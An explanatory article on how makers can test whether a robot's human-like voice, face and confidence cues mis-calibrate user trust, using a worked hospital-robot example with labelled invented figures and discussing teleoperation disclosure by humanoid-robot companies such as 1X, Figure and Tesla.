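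## How can a maker test a product's effect on trust before release, and what do makers do now?

A maker chooses a product's voice, body and confidence signals before release, so it has to predict how they will affect people's trust. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers usually test trust by varying how trustworthy a system is and measuring how much people rely on it. In this tradition, trust counts as appropriate only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. The maker has to vary the design too, because a test with a single design can't show whether a friendlier voice or face would have changed the result.

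### Two designs at two levels of reliability

Suppose a company makes a hospital robot that leads visitors to clinics. It builds a plain version, with a wheeled base, a screen and a clear synthetic voice, and a human-like version, with a face, a name and a warm, natural voice. In the test, each version goes to the right clinic on either 60% or 90% of trips, and each volunteer meets only one of the four combinations. All figures in this example are invented.

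The researchers script the robot's route and words so that both designs take the same wrong turns. Any difference in trust between the designs at the same reliability then comes from the human-like cues, and any difference between 60% and 90% reliability within one design comes from competence. The maker still has to measure each finished version's accuracy separately, because training a language model to be warm can make it wrong more often.

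Each volunteer makes ten trips through a mock ward with an appointment card. The researchers record whether the volunteer follows the robot and whether the robot is right. Ten trips are better than one because people adjust as they see the robot succeed and fail, and the order of its errors can matter. Pagliarani and colleagues cite research in which sequences of errors affected trust, particularly near the end of an interaction. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants worked through 30 problems in a row with an AI assistant that was right 71% of the time, or 64% in an overconfident version. To account for the effect of order, the researchers drew ten sequences of problems for each setting and assigned people to them at random.

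Ratings alone would not be enough to test a product's effect on trust. Pagliarani and colleagues mention an experiment in which people rated a visibly faulty home robot as less reliable and less trustworthy but still carried out its requests, including irreversible ones.

Suppose the volunteers follow the hospital robot this often:

| | Robot right on 60% of trips | Robot right on 90% of trips | Resolution |
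|---|---|---|---|
| Plain design | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| Human-like design | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| Added by the human-like design | 20 points | 5 points | |

The human-like design halves resolution, and it adds the most reliance where the robot is weakest.

How often people follow a robot isn't the same as how reliable they think it is. Suppose the wall signs get a visitor to the right clinic 70% of the time. Someone who knew this, and couldn't spot the robot's mistakes, should never follow the 60% reliable robot and always follow the 90% reliable one. So this table doesn't show that the human-like design matches trust to reliability better, even though people follow it on exactly 60% of trips when it is 60% reliable and follow the plain design at rates 20 points below the robot's reliability at both levels.

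To find out who is better off, the researchers have to count right and wrong turns separately. Here is one way the same results could break down per 100 trips, if 70% of the people who ignore the robot find the clinic by the signs:

| Per 100 trips | Plain, 60% | Human-like, 60% | Plain, 90% | Human-like, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the robot to the right clinic | 30 | 39 | 66 | 69 |
| Followed the robot to the wrong clinic | 10 | 21 | 4 | 6 |
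| Ignored the robot and found the clinic | 42 | 28 | 21 | 17.5 |
| Total who reached the right clinic | 72 | 67 | 87 | 86.5 |

With the 60% robot, 11 of the 20 extra people who follow the human-like design go to the wrong clinic. In total, 67 people arrive, fewer than the 70 who would have arrived with signs and no robot.

A good design could produce the same headline percentages. If the robot had been right on all 20 of the extra trips, 50 people would have followed it to the right clinic and 28 would have found their own way, for a total of 78. Resolution would still have fallen to 15 points. A fall in resolution is therefore a reason to check the split between right and wrong turns, which shows whether people are worse off.

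The test needs a fairly large sample because its main result is a difference between two differences. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in resolution from 30 points to 15, the researchers need about 306 independent trips per combination. One person's ten trips aren't independent, since some people follow robots readily and others rarely do. If the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.3, the test needs about 113 people per combination, or roughly 450 in all. The 90% robot will be wrong only once per volunteer on average, so the test will give only a rough estimate of how people respond to its mistakes.

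### Choosing the voice, body and signals

In this example, the maker first has to decide where the robot should work. Suppose the 60% figure comes from a newly rebuilt wing and the 90% figure from the main corridors. In the new wing, even the plain robot gets only two more people per 100 to their clinics than the signs do, so the maker could keep the robot out of that wing until it has a better map.

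If the hospital wants it there anyway, the plain design is the safer choice. On the main corridors the two designs do about equally well, and a friendlier face only reduces the number of people who ignore good directions from 24 to 21 per 100 trips. A short demonstration of the robot finding a clinic might reduce that number more.

The test compares complete designs, so it can't show which cue made people follow one design more than the other. To find out, the maker would need a follow-up test that pairs the human-like voice with the plain body and the plain voice with the human-like body. Earlier experiments are a poor guide to which cue matters more, because speech seemed to matter more than the body in the drone task, while the humanoid had a clear lead in the virtual fire and shooting.

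Until then, the maker can choose each feature for its function. The voice should be the one that visitors understand best in a noisy corridor, and it should hesitate only when the robot is unsure. The body should be tall enough for visitors to keep in view, and an arrow or a turning head should show the next turn. A white coat or a stethoscope would suggest medical knowledge that the robot doesn't have.

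Researchers should measure that last risk separately. Pagliarani and colleagues describe a user who has seen a robot grasp objects reliably and assumes that it will also hand them over safely. Similarly, a visitor whom a robot has guided to the right clinic three times might ask it whether to eat before a scan. The test should include a question like this, and the researchers should count how many people act on the answer. A robot that calls a nurse instead of answering would avoid the problem.

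The maker could have the robot stop at the door of the new wing, say that it often goes to the wrong clinic beyond that point, and show the colour of the signs to follow and a button that calls a porter. The maker could then repeat the test with this signal to see whether people follow fewer of the robot's wrong turns without following fewer of its right ones.

The averages may also hide people who need more protection. In their example of a robot handing a cup to a hospital patient, Pagliarani and colleagues first list the patients, visitors and staff who might be nearby, and their abilities and vulnerabilities. If the robot can't identify which group someone belongs to, it applies the most cautious limits. The researchers also recommend recording how often people override a robot or avoid it unnecessarily. With a guide robot, for example, a visitor might wait 20 minutes for a porter when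 the robot could have shown them the way.

### What the test would miss

Pagliarani and colleagues note that novelty effects fade over weeks, but a test in a mock ward lasts an afternoon. Most hospital visitors will be meeting the robot for the first time, so the volunteers' first trips represent them best. Nurses and regular outpatients will see it for months, and only a long trial on a real ward could detect whether they come to overtrust it.

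Researchers can put volunteers in the mock ward under time pressure, but they can't make them feel the fear of a parent looking for a child in the emergency department. In the Georgia Tech studies, people who saw a robot make mistakes on a screen lost trust in it, while people in a smoky corridor followed it despite its mistakes.

Most volunteers will be healthy adults, but a hospital also has many children and older visitors. Children may overestimate what a talking robot can do. Older visitors may find it harder to hear a warning or read a sign, so ignoring the robot may affect them differently. The maker should recruit enough people from both groups to report their results separately.

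A software update might raise the robot's reliability in the new wing from 60% to 85%, or lower it in the main corridors, and the test results would then no longer apply. A sensible routine would be to measure the robot's accuracy in each part of the building after every update, and to repeat the test with people when accuracy changes by more than, say, five percentage points or when the robot's voice or body changes.

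Scripts also limit tests of products that hold open conversations. Jones and colleagues point out that earlier studies of reliance mostly used fixed formats, such as a yes-or-no cue or a static explanation. A real conversation gives people more evidence of a system's competence, but it also gives the system more chances to persuade them through rhetoric.

### What OpenAI wrote about human-like voices

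OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, a safety document for the 2024 model behind ChatGPT's natural-sounding voice, has a section on anthropomorphism and emotional reliance. OpenAI wrote there that delivering false information in a human-like voice might lead to "increasingly miscalibrated trust". During early testing, some users spoke to the model as if they had a bond with it, for example by saying "This is our last day together."

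OpenAI thought these cases appeared benign but wanted to study how such feelings develop over longer periods and in more varied groups of users. It also expected that a model that remembers details and completes tasks would be a compelling product but might lead people to over-rely on it. The section does not report any test of whether people believe more wrong answers when the answers are spoken.

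The document's health section has a related gap. OpenAI ran 22 tests of clinical knowledge, all in text, and GPT-4o beat its predecessor on 21 of them. The company had found that the model's refusals of harmful requests carried over from text to speech, but said further work was needed to learn whether its clinical knowledge did too. So OpenAI had measured the accuracy of written answers, while its concern was about trust in spoken ones. To run the crossed test on a voice assistant, a maker would have to measure both the accuracy of spoken answers and users' trust in them.

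### Who is operating the robot?

People watching a humanoid robot may not know whether they are seeing its own skill or a human operator's. Many makers use teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance, often with a virtual-reality headset. If a robot succeeds on 90% of chores with an operator and 60% alone, a buyer who can't tell the difference may expect it to succeed on 90% alone.

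On *NEO*, the product page for its soft-bodied home humanoid, 1X offered early owners "basic autonomy". For complex chores the robot doesn't know, owners can schedule an "Expert" from 1X to supervise it remotely. The company's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, admitted that remote operators would do most of the work at first, according to The Jerusalem Post. Early buyers would have to let operators see into their homes, but they could decide when an operator took control, blur people's figures and set no-go zones.

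In July, *Home robots already walk* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that 1X still offered remote operation and called NEO's autonomy a work in progress. By October, 1X was describing NEO as working "autonomously by default". Both phrases concern who controls the robot, but an owner would also need to know how often it succeeds at each chore by itself.

Gadget Review's *This $20,000 Robot Lets Remote Operators Watch You Through Its Eyes* points out that an operator sees everything NEO's cameras capture. People in the home therefore need to know when an operator is in control. 1X says NEO's ear rings show battery level and attention, among other things. A maker could use a similar signal for remote operation, and test whether people understand it by asking owners, and visitors who have never seen the robot, who is in control at a given moment.

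Demonstration videos vary in how clearly they show who is controlling the robot. When The Wall Street Journal tried NEO in October 2025, a voice explained, "I am a remote operator in a different room in the building." The reviewer Marques Brownlee noted that 1X's own video labelled two scenes as autonomous, one where NEO answered a door and one where it put away dishes. Børnich replied that every action shown as AI was fully autonomous. Viewers had to infer that the unlabelled scenes might involve an operator.

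Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), which describes this exchange, also checked ten videos from six makers for labels showing whether the robot was autonomous. Three videos, all from Figure, were labeled autonomous, and one from AGIBOT was partially labeled. Five from Unitree, Boston Dynamics and UBTECH had no label either way, and the site could not check the one from 1X. The sample is small, and a missing label doesn't mean that a person was controlling the robot. Unitree labels some of its posts as fully autonomous.

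Accidents sometimes lead the public to suspect that a person is controlling a robot remotely. At a Tesla event in Miami in December 2025, an Optimus robot knocked over some water bottles, raised its hands to its head and fell backwards. Viewers thought it had copied an operator taking off a headset. Popular Science's *2025 proved humanoid robots are here to stay. And fall down* (2025) reports that Tesla did not respond to a request for comment but had admitted to remote operation at earlier events.

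Figure has come closest to publishing the success rate that owners need. In early 2026, the company showed a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher for four minutes, and stated in *Introducing Helix 02* that nobody had intervened. This one success shows that the robot can do the task, but not how often it would succeed.

In September 2026, Figure tested a newer model in 30 homes that the robot had never entered. The robot had to tidy toys, make beds and fold towels, and it succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts (56%), according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. Figure gave no credit for partial success and counted an attempt as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. The robot had practised the same three chores elsewhere, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, so the result doesn't show how it would cope with a new chore.

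This is the company's own test, but its rules are strict, and most disclosure laws don't require such a figure. The figure is also close to the 60% level at which the human-like design did the most harm in the hospital example.

### Why makers choose human-like designs

Makers have practical reasons for some human-like features. 1X says in a press release that NEO can learn from ordinary internet videos of people because its design is as close to human as possible. Figure also trains its robots on recordings of human behaviour, and the same robot without that training succeeded in only 9% of attempts in the 30-home test. These are good reasons to give robots human-like arms, hands and proportions, but learning from people in this way doesn't require a face or a name.

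Remote operation has a similar justification, because the operator's actions become training data. Børnich told buyers that 1X could not improve the product without data from their homes. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that Unitree also tells customers most tasks will need remote operation while its robots learn.

Safety features can raise trust too. 1X covers NEO in a soft material for cushioning, which is sensible in a home. Pagliarani and colleagues cite a caregiving study in which one short encounter with a soft gripper increased people's trust in robots.

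A company can also arrive at a misleading design by measuring the wrong thing. If the maker of the hospital robot compared the designs only by how often people followed them, averaged over both levels of reliability, the human-like one would score higher, at 67.5% to 55%. It would probably score higher on enjoyment too. The maker could honestly believe it had picked the better product, because those figures don't include people who reach the wrong clinic. Pagliarani and colleagues make the broader point that commercial incentives reward adoption, engagement and perceived capability.

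Competition also discourages candour, because a maker that labels every remotely operated scene may look less advanced than a rival that labels none. Børnich wrote that 1X had chosen not to promise anything that didn't already work, "hopefully breaking with the trend". Candour may help makers later, since Pagliarani and colleagues cite research in which people who started with low expectations of a robot were less disappointed and judged it more favourably. They also propose that makers standardise the signals that show what a robot can and can't do, as is done with traffic signals. People could then apply what they learned from one company's robot to another's, and no company would have to be the only one showing its robots' limits.
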